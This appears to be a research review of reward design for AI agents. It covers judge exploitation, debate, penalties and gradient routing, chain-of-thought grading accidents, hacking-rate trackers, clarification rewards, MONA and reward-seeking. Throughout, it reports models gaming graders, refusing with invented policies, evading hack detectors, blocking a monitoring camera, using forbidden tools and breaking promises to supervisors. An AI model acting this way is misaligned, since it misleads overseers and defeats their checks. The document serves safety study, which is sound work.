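The odds ratio covers the first 60 steps, before any hacking. A value of 1 means the feature is equally common in good and bad answers, and a value below 1 means it is more common in bad ones. The model learned to exploit the bonus sooner in runs where the feature was already more common in good answers, probably because learning to give good answers also reinforced the feature. There were only six runs, but their order stayed the same when the researchers changed the size of the bonus.

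No hacking appeared in the other two runs, which tested tone on instructions and format on health questions. The researchers suspect the features were too rare for the model to discover in time. A developer who watched only these two runs might have concluded that the judge was sound, although its bias was as large as in the other runs.

Exploiting the bonus reduced the model's real ability. Qwen3-4B scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise. Scores on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, often showed little decline. After instruction training, the self-praising model scored higher on Arena-Hard (10.5) than the model trained without a bias (8.5).

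Wang and colleagues also built an agent that reads training logs to find where hacking begins. It has access to the tasks, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not the separate bonus. Its best version's estimates were off by an average of 20 steps, while two simpler monitors that examined one step at a time each missed three of the six cases. All six logs contained hacking, so these results don't measure false alarms. The agent also had to find only one bias at a time, whereas a real judge probably has several.

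### Judges that reason before they score

Letting a judge reason before it scores should make it harder to fool. Liu, Yu and colleagues tested this using GPT-OSS-120B as the standard of quality (*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, 2026). They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its 0-to-9 scores, then used those judges to train other models. Some judges scored directly, while others reasoned first. Most of the reasoning judges had learned by imitating GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning.

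The table shows each judge's agreement with GPT-OSS-120B, on a scale where 100 is perfect, and how GPT-OSS-120B rated the models trained with it.

| Judge used in training | Agreement | Rating of the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | fell as training continued |
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | fell as training continued |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning, without imitation | 86.0 | fell as training continued |
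| Qwen3-4B, reasoning, with imitation | 85.9 | rose to a high level |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning, with imitation | 89.3 | rose to a high level |

A judge's agreement with the standard on a fixed set of answers did not predict the results of training with that judge. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with the standard slightly less than the 14-billion-parameter judge, but led to far better ratings. Larger judges without reasoning only delayed the decline, and a penalty for drifting from the original model did not prevent it.

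The good ratings were misleading. Liu and colleagues read 100 answers from a Llama-3.1-8B model trained with the smaller reasoning judge and found the same strategy throughout. The model refused the request, cited an invented policy that forbade it and praised its own refusal. GPT-OSS-120B still gave these answers high scores after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against the strategy.

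The strategy also fooled GPT-4.1, which had played no part in training. On the creative-writing section of Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 preferred this model's answers to those of a baseline about 90 per cent of the time, nearly matching OpenAI's much stronger o3. A model trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers found a related strategy and came close to o3 on difficult general prompts too, scoring 86.2 per cent against o3's 86.8. The two Qwen models that the researchers trained scored much lower on Arena-Hard.

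The judges that imitated GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning may also have learned its weaknesses, which would explain why an answer that fooled the small judge also fooled the large one. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4.1 had the same weakness. A second judge from another company is therefore a poor safeguard against a strategy that works on language models in general. A person who read a few of the answers would have noticed the problem immediately.

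### How much of this applies to agents

All three experiments trained models to write single answers without using tools. There is less controlled evidence on agents. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, point out that most known cases of reward hacking were discovered after the fact, in frontier systems where controlled study is impractical. They adapted a classic set of safety tasks in small grid worlds so that language-model agents can attempt them in text.

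According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, Anthropic ran a larger experiment in which Qi and colleagues deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst environments they could find, including impossible or badly specified tasks. The model then cheated on many other graded tasks. This suggests that an agent trained on flawed tasks can learn a general habit of looking for ways to cheat, as well as the particular exploits those tasks allow.

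Agents also have more ways to influence their critics than a model that only writes an answer. They can edit files, change the environment in which the tests run or search for an existing solution, as the Qwen Team's coding agents did. But the strategies in the three experiments all depended on wording, which wouldn't affect a check of the airline's reservation database.

### Training a critic alongside the agent

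The critic can also be trained to adapt to the agent. *RLAC* (2025), short for reinforcement learning with an adversarial critic, trains both together. The critic predicts the most likely fault in a piece of work, such as a false claim or an unhandled case in a program, and an external check determines whether the fault is real. The critic is rewarded for finding real faults, and the agent is rewarded for avoiding them. In the rebooking case, the critic might challenge the refund date, and a program could then look it up.

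In experiments on factual writing and code, RLAC did better than both checking every criterion and keeping the critic fixed. With the external check, the critic gains nothing by inventing a fault, but the method only works for faults that the check can verify. The experiments again involved single answers.

Debate relies on a judge instead of an external check. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed unchanged during training. In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and the judge voted on it eight times. In debate, the same model also played an opponent that criticised the solution before the vote. If six of the eight votes accepted the solution, the writer received a reward of 0.75 and the opponent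 0.25.

Without an opponent, the reward kept rising while accuracy improved and then fell. The model learned to add remarks that imitated the judge, and almost every solution contained them by 60 per cent of the way through training. The judge's analysis shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With an opponent, the judge's verdicts stayed about as accurate as before, and the solutions didn't get worse after their peak.

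Accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6 per cent without debate, 74.7 per cent with it, and 77.3 per cent when the model trained on the correct answers, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap. Accuracy with debate also held up, which matters more than the higher peak for tasks without answer keys, because the developer can't tell when to stop training.

Some of this stability may come from slower training. Kenton and colleagues trained debate at a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the model to write solutions. Other changes didn't help. When the judge compared two solutions side by side, the model learned to exploit the judge faster than in the baseline. In preliminary experiments, an untrained opponent did no better than no opponent.

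The opponent also learned to exploit the judge. Without a length limit, it won almost every debate with long objections, so the researchers restricted it to 150 words. It still used bold type and quibbled over the wording of problems. With a weakened judge, it invented quotations. Letting the writer reply to the objections partly made up for the judge's weakness.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that a dishonest opponent is acceptable because developers discard it after training and keep only the model that writes solutions. They concede that the word limit may prevent the opponent from explaining subtle errors. In subjective tasks, a judge may find it harder to distinguish a real objection from a merely persuasive one.

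### Whether to penalise a detected hack

Developers can reduce the reward for a hack they detect during training, as the Qwen Team did with its behaviour monitor, but the agent may then learn to evade the detector instead of giving up the hack.

Suppose an agent succeeds on 30 per cent of attempts when it works honestly, and also knows two versions of a hack that always pass the tests. A monitor catches the obvious version 90 per cent of the time and the subtle one 20 per cent. An attempt that passes the tests earns 1, or 0 if the monitor catches it. The average reward is 0.1 for the obvious version, 0.3 for honest work and 0.8 for the subtle version, so training removes the obvious hack and reinforces the subtle one. If each caught attempt earns −1 instead of 0, the subtle version still averages 0.6, more than honest work.

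Ignoring the detector would be worse, because both hacks would then receive a reward of 1. The penalty works if the detector catches every version of the hack often enough that honest work earns a higher average reward. This is hardest to achieve on difficult tasks, where honest work rarely succeeds. Discarding the attempts the detector catches doesn't solve the problem, because the subtle hacks it misses remain in the training data.

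A talk on *Gradient Routing*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that a penalty can encourage a model to keep a capability and stop showing it only where the penalty applies. Gradient routing instead lets the model learn the behaviour but controls where in the network it does so.

Normally, every training example can change all of the model's weights. In gradient routing, the developer lets examples of unwanted behaviour change only a removable part of the network, then deletes that part after training. *GRAFT* (2026) applies this method to detected hacks, so training does not push the agent to hide them.

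The method can also catch some hacks that the detector misses. Once the removable part produces the hack during training, training puts less pressure on the rest of the network to learn it. The original *Gradient Routing* post reports that developers can isolate and remove information even when the labels are imperfect.

Results for reward hacking depend on whether the hacks are labelled. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* reports that earlier methods that used labelled hacks suppressed hacking almost completely. The post's method needs no labels and prepares the removable part of the model with artificial examples. It suppressed about 63 per cent of the hacking, and according to the post's title, it doesn't yet work under realistic conditions.

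Developers can also try to limit what an agent infers from a successful hack. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* summarises an Anthropic study in which learning to hack led to broader misconduct, such as sabotage. Three measures worked against this: preventing the hacking, varied safety training, and inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that the exploit is allowed. When the UK's AI Security Institute reproduced the study with open models, it found consistent hacking but inconsistent effects on other behaviour. These results make a strong case for preventing hacking, but they don't show whether a penalty prevents it or hides it.

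### Keeping the grader away from the agent's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. This reasoning often reveals a hack that is hard to recognise from the actions alone. In 2025, OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* described a test on one of the company's most advanced models during training on coding tasks. A monitor based on the weaker GPT-4o detected reward hacking much better when it could read the chain of thought than when it saw only the agent's actions and outputs.

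OpenAI has a policy against showing the critic an agent's chain of thought, because an agent that loses reward for incriminating thoughts may stop writing them down and continue to misbehave. The company says its earlier research showed this can happen. Developers can still use the chain of thought to detect problems, as long as the result doesn't affect the reward. In the debate experiment, the judge also never saw either player's private reasoning.

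The policy against grading the chain of thought can be broken by accident. In 2026, OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reported that graders had seen the chain of thought in some training runs. This affected GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and the small versions of GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4. OpenAI found the errors with a new automated system. The company saw no clear loss in how well monitors could read these models' reasoning but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it kept the policy.

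OpenAI had shown an early draft to Redwood Research, an independent AI safety organisation. Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* welcomes the disclosure and says that OpenAI changed the text to address its most important criticisms. It also calls for companies to seek outside feedback on whether their evidence supports their safety claims. The LessWrong version raises the broader concern of whether companies will develop practices that catch such errors before they affect several frontier models.

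Anthropic has had similar accidents. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* cites the company's report that a technical error exposed about 8 per cent of chains of thought to the reward function during Claude Mythos's training. The same error affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, which had already had a smaller exposure from another error.

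OpenAI's analysis found no clear effect, which is reassuring about those runs but doesn't establish how much exposure is safe. The effect probably depends on how often the grader saw the reasoning and whether its contents changed the score. Hiding the reasoning from graders doesn't guarantee that it will be honest. The AI Security Institute's reproduction also linked unfaithful reasoning to the penalty for drifting from the reference model, and that penalty doesn't grade the reasoning.

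### Hacking rates of deployed models

On 1 December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of AI risks that includes a test of reward hacking. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which is based on reporting by TechCrunch, gives these rates over 25 scenarios:

| Model | Hacking rate (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1 |
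| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google DeepMind) | 62.8 |

Gray Swan's own announcement (2026) differs slightly. It gives the lowest rates as between 0.7 and 9.5 per cent and includes GPT-6 Astra, but not GPT-6.2 Astra, among the models in that range. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models rank at the top in both accounts.

The gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be due to chance, but smaller gaps are hard to interpret with only 25 scenarios. A model that always hacked in one scenario and never in the others would score 4 per cent, so one scenario could account for the difference between Astra and the two Claude models. If each scenario tends to produce either hacking or honest work, rates near 50 per cent have a standard error of up to 10 points, which makes the order of Grok and Gemini uncertain.

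A scenario can only test for hacking if it offers something to exploit, so Gemini 3.8 Flash may cheat less often on ordinary tasks than its rate of 62.8 per cent suggests. Astra's rate was 0.8 per cent, but it might still exploit an opening that the scenarios don't contain. The test also misses any hack that its grader fails to recognise. Some models may behave well because they reason about being graded. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure this tendency.

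A low rate could come from better critics, cleaner training tasks, later safety training or practice on similar tests, so the rates don't identify the cause of the differences. A low rate also doesn't mean that a model will handle other risks well. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that results vary with the type of test, and that Google's Gemini 4 Argon was among the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the content it read.

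Gray Swan funds its public evaluations itself and says it keeps full editorial control, but it has commercial ties to the companies it rates. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI as clients and notes that Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The clients include the developers of the worst-ranked models, so these ties don't obviously bias the results in one direction, but they are a reason for others to repeat the tests.

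### Whether a fixed reward can last

The Qwen Team concludes that no fixed reward function stays effective as the agent improves. Brown-Cohen and Kenton similarly hypothesise that a strongly optimised agent will find the flaws in any fixed source of reward unless something in training prevents it. Every model they trained against an unassisted judge learned to exploit it, as did every model Liu and colleagues trained with a judge that didn't reason.

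Taken literally, the claim goes beyond the evidence. GPT-OSS-120B remained a useful judge throughout Mahmoud and colleagues' training runs, even though its rubrics were incomplete. In the debate study, a check against the correct answers still gave the highest accuracy. Two of the planted biases in CHERRL were never exploited. However, every experiment is finite and a longer run might have ended differently, so the claim is hard to refute.

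The results better support the narrower claim that a fixed critic remains useful until the agent finds an error that earns more reward than doing the task properly. The agent may find one within a hundred training steps if the behaviour that exploits it is common and easy to produce, or not at all during a run if that behaviour is rare. A database check with a correct target may have no such error for the part of the task it covers. A language-model judge that reads free text almost certainly has some, so its developer should expect to revise it.

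Changing the critic is not enough by itself. In the debate experiment, the opponent changed at every step and still learned to mislead the judge, which couldn't independently check the opponent's objections. An updated critic needs new information about which attempts really succeeded, from people, executed checks or evidence the previous critic didn't see.

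## How reward design affects an agent's autonomy

An agent's autonomy is how much it does without asking. The reward can affect when the agent asks a question, when it stops, and its scope, meaning the tools, accounts and files it uses. In the rebooking case, an agent with too much autonomy might choose between two later flights without checking which the passenger prefers. It might also keep trying to book long after the flights are full, or cancel a stranger's ticket to free a seat. A reward that corrects one of these faults may not correct the others.

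### Why a success reward never favours stopping

Suppose the critic returns 1 for a correct booking and 0 for anything else, and another attempt would succeed with probability $s$. The average reward for trying again is

$$s \times 1 + (1-s) \times 0 = s$$

An agent that stops and admits failure earns 0. Since $s$ can't be negative, stopping is never better than another attempt, and it ties only when success is impossible. Even with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, carrying on has the higher expected reward. A turn limit eventually stops the agent, but it doesn't change this comparison at any earlier turn.

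Group-relative training does not favour an honest admission of failure over a wrong result. If one of eight attempts books the right flight, one reports that it couldn't, and six book the wrong flight, the honest report gets an advantage of −0.38, the same as the six wrong bookings. With an imperfect judge, an honest report can score lower than a false claim of success. The example judge accepts 30 per cent of failures, so a failed attempt that claims success might earn an average reward of 0.3, while one that admits failure earns nothing.

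A developer can make stopping worthwhile for an agent by penalising each attempt or by rewarding an honest admission of failure. With a penalty of 0.05 per attempt, the agent should stop once its chance of success falls below 5 per cent. With a reward of 0.2 for admitting failure, it should stop below 20 per cent. But on tasks where one attempt in ten succeeds, that reward makes giving up the better choice from the start, and the agent may never produce the successes it needs to learn from. Rewarding admissions only on impossible tasks avoids this, but requires the developer to know which tasks are impossible.

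### When a question is worth its cost

Asking takes up the user's time, so the agent should ask only when a mistake is likely or serious enough. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, put a price on both. Their simulated household robot watches a person begin an activity, infers what help they need and decides whether to ask before acting. In the version trained with reinforcement learning, the reward depends on whether the robot's own choice would have been right. Here $c$ is the cost of a question:

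| | Own choice would be right | Own choice would be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Robot acts alone | 1 | −1 |
| Robot asks | −c | 1 − c |

Let $q$ be the probability that acting alone would be wrong. Asking then earns $q(1-c) - (1-q)c = q - c$ on average, and acting alone earns $(1-q) - q = 1 - 2q$. Asking is better when $q - c > 1 - 2q$, which gives

$$q > \frac{1+c}{3}$$

If the penalty is $c = 0.2$ for asking a question and 1 for a wrong solo action, the agent should ask when it has more than a 40 per cent chance of being wrong. If the penalty for a wrong solo action is $L$, the threshold is $(1+c)/(2+L)$, so raising $L$ from 1 to 4 lowers the threshold from 0.4 to 0.2.

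The threshold is high because the table treats an unnecessary question as a failure, giving the robot no reward even if it then helps correctly. Even with no penalty for questions, the agent would need a one-in-three chance of being wrong before asking increased its expected reward. If the reward function instead gave 1 for the right final result and subtracted 0.2 per question, asking would increase expected reward above a 10 per cent chance of error. Two developers could agree on the penalty for a question and still train agents that ask at very different levels of doubt.

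In the rebooking case, suppose two later flights have seats and the agent thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the passenger would reject its choice. It should book without asking if the penalty is 1, but ask first if the penalty is 4. It has no reason to ask about the passenger's fare type, because it can look that up.

The agent's decision to ask for consent to the cancellation shouldn't depend on this calculation, because the airline requires consent even if the passenger is 99 per cent certain to agree. The penalty would have to exceed 118 to make asking worthwhile at a 1 per cent chance of refusal, so a program that blocks the cancellation until the passenger agrees is better than a penalty.

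He and colleagues tested their robot with ten simulated people over several days. They measured clarification utility, the share of steps where the robot gave correct help divided by one plus the number of questions per step. A robot that helps correctly in 60 per cent of steps without asking any questions scores 0.60. If it asks one question every two steps, it must help correctly in 90 per cent of steps to score the same.

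The policies trained with reinforcement learning, or with separate penalties for errors and questions, were highly accurate and asked a moderate number of questions. They often asked a lot at first, then less as they learned about the person. A robot prompted with two worked examples was also accurate, but it asked the most questions. Robots using more cautious prompting methods sometimes asked too little and acted while still uncertain. The robots also had a daily limit on questions, so the reward wasn't the only thing limiting how often they asked.

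### Finding out what the instructions leave out

In PACT, the robot decides at two fixed points before each action whether to ask, but a software agent may discover only halfway through a task that it lacks information it needs. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) introduces 300 such tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries. Each task contains three to five blockers, or pieces of information that are missing, ambiguous or contradictory. For example, a query might have to count "quick pit stops" in a racing database that doesn't define "quick".

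The agent can ask questions of a simulated person, a language model with a list of the blockers and their answers. If a question targets a blocker, the agent gets the answer. Otherwise, it gets the reply "irrelevant question". The designers tried to choose blockers that the agent couldn't resolve by guessing or searching, and kept only tasks that the reference models could almost never solve without asking.

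The benchmark's measure, Ask-F1, combines precision (the share of questions that target a blocker) and recall (the share of blockers the agent resolves):

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

An agent that resolves four of five blockers by asking 50 questions has 80 per cent recall but 8 per cent precision, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5 per cent.

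The table shows the share of tasks that models solved in at least one of three attempts, first when they were given all the missing information and then when they had to ask for it.

| Model | Queries, information supplied (%) | Queries, must ask (%) | Software, information supplied (%) | Software, must ask (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 67.3 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 84.7 | 5.3 |
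| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 69.1 | 9.4 |

The later GPT-5.5 solved 27 per cent of the query tasks and 32 per cent of the software tasks when it had to ask.

Part of the drop comes from the requirement to resolve every blocker. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61 per cent of blockers in the query tasks. If its chance of resolving each blocker were independent of the others, it would resolve all four in a typical task only 14 per cent of the time, and would do so at least once in three attempts about 36 per cent of the time, which is close to its actual score. An agent can therefore ask sensible questions fairly often and still fail most tasks.

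The models failed in different ways. GPT-5.4 asked fewer than two questions per task and often proceeded on a wrong assumption. Gemini asked 6.6 questions per query task, but only about a third of them were about a blocker. Claude sometimes recognised that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. On query tasks without the question tool, there were only 20 failures in which Claude pursued the wrong goal or knowingly delivered bad work, and 45 per cent of them were of this kind. A reward for task success gives a stuck agent no reason to report the problem, but the benchmark doesn't show that such a reward caused Claude's behaviour.

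### Turning Ask-F1 into a reward

Ask-F1 gives one number at the end of a task, so for training, Trinh and colleagues replaced it with more frequent rewards. The agent earns 0.3 for each question that targets a new blocker and loses 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. At the end, it also earns a reward equal to the share of blockers it found. The reward has no term for solving the task.

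This reward tolerates more questions than Ask-F1 does. Take two agents working on a task with four blockers:

| Agent | Ask-F1 (%) | Training reward |
|---|---|---|
| Three questions, all relevant, three blockers found | 86 | 1.65 |
| Eight questions, four relevant, all four blockers found | 67 | 1.80 |

Ask-F1 ranks the first agent higher, while the training reward ranks the second higher. Finding the last blocker is worth 0.55, so the agent can ask five irrelevant questions on the way and still gain slightly. The training reward's ranking may be better for a task that fails unless the agent finds every blocker, but it may not be better for a customer who has to answer eight questions.

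The researchers trained Qwen3-32B on 120 tasks in one domain and tested it on 30 new tasks in each domain. Precision, recall and the share of solved tasks all improved in the training domain. Training on database queries also improved asking in software tasks, and vice versa, though by less.

Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it can't resolve, rather than learning rules specific to one domain. The transfer between domains supports this, but both domains use the same question tool, and every task in both contains blockers. A model that had only become more willing to ask would also find more blockers in the other domain. Testing the trained model on tasks with complete instructions would show whether it had also learned when not to ask. The size of the gains is also uncertain, because each domain has 30 test tasks and a single task accounts for more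 than three percentage points.

### Paying for the information in the answer

The reward in HiL-Bench requires a list of the correct questions for every task. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, avoid this by measuring how much the user's reply helps. Their method, CIGAsk, uses a frozen language model that doesn't change during training. It compares the probability this model gives to the correct answer $y$ with and without the user's reply $u$:

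$$\text{IG} = \log P(y \mid \text{conversation with } u) - \log P(y \mid \text{conversation without } u)$$

In one example, a user asks about an "operating loss carryforward", and the table lists figures for 2018 and 2019. If the agent asks "Could you provide more context?", the user just repeats the request, so the probability of the correct answer hardly changes and the reward is close to zero. If the agent asks which period the user means, the user replies "as of December 31, 2019". If this raised the probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the gain would be log 3, or about 1.10. CIGAsk multiplies the gain by 0.3, so the reward would be about 0.33.

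The information reward trains the agent in what to ask, but it provides no signal if the agent never asks. A second reward therefore covers when to ask, and it requires a label for whether the request is ambiguous. The agent gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request and loses 0.3 for failing to ask about one. It also loses 0.3 for asking about a clear request, and gets 0 for answering a clear request directly. Taken alone, this reward favors asking when the chance of ambiguity is above one in three, the same threshold as in PACT when questions carry no penalty. Changing the 0.3 wouldn't move this threshold, because all the rewards would scale equally.

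The table shows how each part affected the performance of a 7-billion-parameter model on PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables. The answer score ranges from 0 to 1 and measures word overlap with the correct answer.

| Reward in training | Asks about ambiguous requests (%) | Asks about clear requests (%) | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 8.7 | 3.5 | 0.683 |
| Answer and information | 17.1 | 3.6 | 0.736 |
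| Answer and ambiguity | 76.3 | 16.7 | 0.744 |
| All three | 87.3 | 26.0 | 0.795 |

The ambiguity reward clearly changed how often the model asked. The differences in answer score are less certain, because each score comes from a single training run. When Li and colleagues changed the ambiguity reward from 0.3 to 0.1 or 0.5, the score fell to about 0.70, below the 0.736 from training without that reward. Either the method is very sensitive to this setting or scores vary by several points between runs.

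Using a frozen model also seems to matter. When the agent being trained supplied the probabilities, the answer score was only 0.607 and the agent asked about 23 per cent of ambiguous requests. Li and colleagues attribute this to the reward changing whenever the agent changes.

### Excessive asking and cooperative users

An agent that asks about most ambiguous requests can still annoy its users by asking about too many clear ones. Only 16 per cent of PACIFIC's requests are ambiguous. Out of 100 PACIFIC requests, the fully trained model would ask about 14 of the 16 ambiguous ones and about 22 of the 84 clear ones, so roughly six in ten of its questions would be unnecessary. The share of unnecessary questions depends on the model. With Gemma-2-9B in place of the Qwen model, the same method asked for clarification on 81.3 per cent of ambiguous requests but only 3.1 per cent of clear ones, so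 most of its questions would be useful.

Penalizing each question can limit this, but the right penalty varies. Asking a passenger at the gate takes little effort, while asking one who is asleep could delay the booking until the flight is full. Frequent questions may also weaken the protection they offer, because a passenger who has confirmed five trivial details may confirm the sixth, a costly cancellation, without reading it. A reward that counts every question equally can't account for these effects.

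All three studies use simulated users who know what they want and usually answer patiently. Real users may misunderstand a question, not know the answer or change their minds. This lowers the value of asking. Suppose a reply resolves the uncertainty only with probability $h$, and the agent otherwise makes the same mistake as before. With a penalty of 1 for a wrong action, PACT's threshold becomes

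$$q > \frac{1+c}{1+2h}$$

With a question cost of 0.2, the threshold rises from 0.4 when replies always help to 0.6 when they help half the time.

Li and colleagues saw a similar effect when they changed the simulated user. With GPT-4o in that role, the agent learned to ask for clarification on 87.3 per cent of ambiguous requests. With the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B, it did so on 46.2 per cent, and its answers were worse. The researchers checked eight conversations by hand and found that the small model's replies matched the user's real intention in only one. For example, when the agent asked which expense the user meant, the model answered research and development instead of selling and administrative expenses. The agent had less reason to question a user who gave wrong answers, but an agent trained this way would ask too few questions of customers who answer correctly.

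Training can also make an agent rely too much on people. HiL-Bench's simulated person has an exact answer to every relevant question, so an agent trained there may come to depend on answers that a real colleague doesn't have. The simulator also makes mistakes. In validation, it recognised 91 per cent of the questions human annotators considered relevant. When it wrongly rejects a question in training, the agent loses 0.1 in reward instead of gaining 0.3.

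### Staying within scope

Asking the user a question helps when the agent doesn't know what they want, but not when it knows an action is forbidden and would earn more reward by taking it.

Suppose the later flight is full. The agent finds another solution 30 per cent of the time with its permitted tools, but succeeds 90 per cent of the time if it uses a forbidden staff function to remove another passenger. Using that function therefore raises its average reward by 0.6. If a critic catches this 30 per cent of the time, the penalty must be above 2 to cancel the gain. Such a low detection rate is plausible, since judges of web agents did badly at noticing side effects. A larger penalty also does more damage when the critic wrongly flags an agent that stayed within scope.

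Not giving the agent the staff function is simpler and more reliable than trying to set the right penalty for using it. A critic that must approve a plan before the agent acts can also block its use. But both measures depend on the developer or the critic recognising the danger, and an agent may reach a forbidden result through several steps that each look harmless.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) address this problem in *MONA*, short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an early action gets credit for the rewards that follow it. MONA removes this credit and instead adds an overseer's approval $a_t$ of the current step:

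$$\text{ordinary: } r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r_t + a_t$$

MONA trains the agent on short-term reward, but the overseer can look ahead and approve a step because it should be useful later. Approval must not depend on how the attempt turned out, or it would bring back the credit for later outcomes that MONA removes. Step-level critics such as AgentPRM differ mainly in that their scores predict the final result.

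For example, a rebooking agent might write a misleading note in the customer's file that later causes the judge to accept a bad booking. Ordinary training reinforces writing the note because a reward follows it. Under MONA, the agent earns nothing extra for the note unless the overseer approves of it at the time.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests and then a program that had to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were too easy, while MONA avoided this. MONA also prevented a model from hiding an applicant's nationality in a summary that it later used to decide on a loan. In a grid world, it prevented an agent from blocking a camera that monitored its work. The overseer didn't have to detect any of these strategies, because later rewards couldn't reinforce the steps that prepared for them.

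MONA doesn't stop an agent from exploiting its critic in a single step, such as by writing a message that flatters the judge. It may also reduce performance. If an unusual early step leads to a better result but the overseer doesn't see why, the agent gets no credit for the step and may never learn it. Relying on the overseer's foresight helps limit the agent's scope, but it is a disadvantage on tasks where the agent could have found a better plan than the overseer.

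Approval can also make stopping worthwhile, because an overseer can reward a clear report that no permitted flight is available.

### Doing the task or pleasing the grader

An agent may ask, stop and stay within scope during training only because it expects a grader to reward this. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a collaboration between OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, studies this possibility and defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that it changes its behaviour according to what it believes the grader rewards. A reward-seeking model may behave well as long as the grader rewards good behaviour, so observers can't identify it from its behaviour alone.

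The researchers changed what the model believed by fine-tuning one copy on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents in which the grader preferred one style of code and OpenAI's leadership preferred another. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If both copies follow the grader, they write different code, and the difference measures reward-seeking.

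Reversing both parties' preferences is essential. In early tests, documents about only one party's preference didn't work because models assumed the other parties wanted the same thing. Stating the preference in the prompt was also unreliable because some models recognised the prompt as a test. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models to please either the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party for each model.

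They then applied it to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. In one test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but it couldn't complete the task without that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Snapshot | Believes the grader rewards completion (%) | Believes the grader rewards honesty (%) | Difference (points) |
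|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| Late in training | 87 | 9 | 78 |

Before reading any documents, the late snapshot broke its promise about as often as the copy that believed the grader rewarded completion. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty almost eliminated the promise-breaking, even though the same documents stated that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task completed. A second test, in which the agent could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports, showed the same pattern.

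Across 14 coding evaluations, the preference for the grader over users, leadership or a fictional law also rose on average during training. Comparisons that didn't involve the grader changed much less, so a growing tendency to follow documents doesn't fully explain the result. In a separate comparison, a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to hack rewards favoured the grader by 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A similar version of Kimi K2.5 changed far less.

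These results come from snapshots without safety training, not the o3 model that OpenAI released. The increase varied between evaluations. The o3 comparison follows a single training run, with no control run that used the same tasks and a different reward, so it can't show which feature of the reward produced the change. Højmark and colleagues caution that differences between the documents could have influenced the result.

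Even so, the study is a reason to doubt good behaviour that a developer has measured only while the agent was being graded. An agent rewarded for asking questions may learn to ask them whenever it thinks a grader is counting. To check for this, the developer would have to test the agent in situations where it has no reason to expect the reward.

### Persistence in long-running models

The longer an agent works, the more chances it has to leave its scope. If each action had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being out of scope, an agent that took 50 actions would leave its scope at least once in about 5 per cent of tasks. At the same rate per action, an agent that took 2,000 actions would do so in about 86 per cent.

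OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a problem with an internal model trained for long tasks. The persistence that helps such a model solve difficult problems also gives it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. During limited use inside the company, the model failed in ways that existing evaluations hadn't captured, and OpenAI paused access. OpenAI notes that evaluations meant for models that work for shorter periods may miss such actions.

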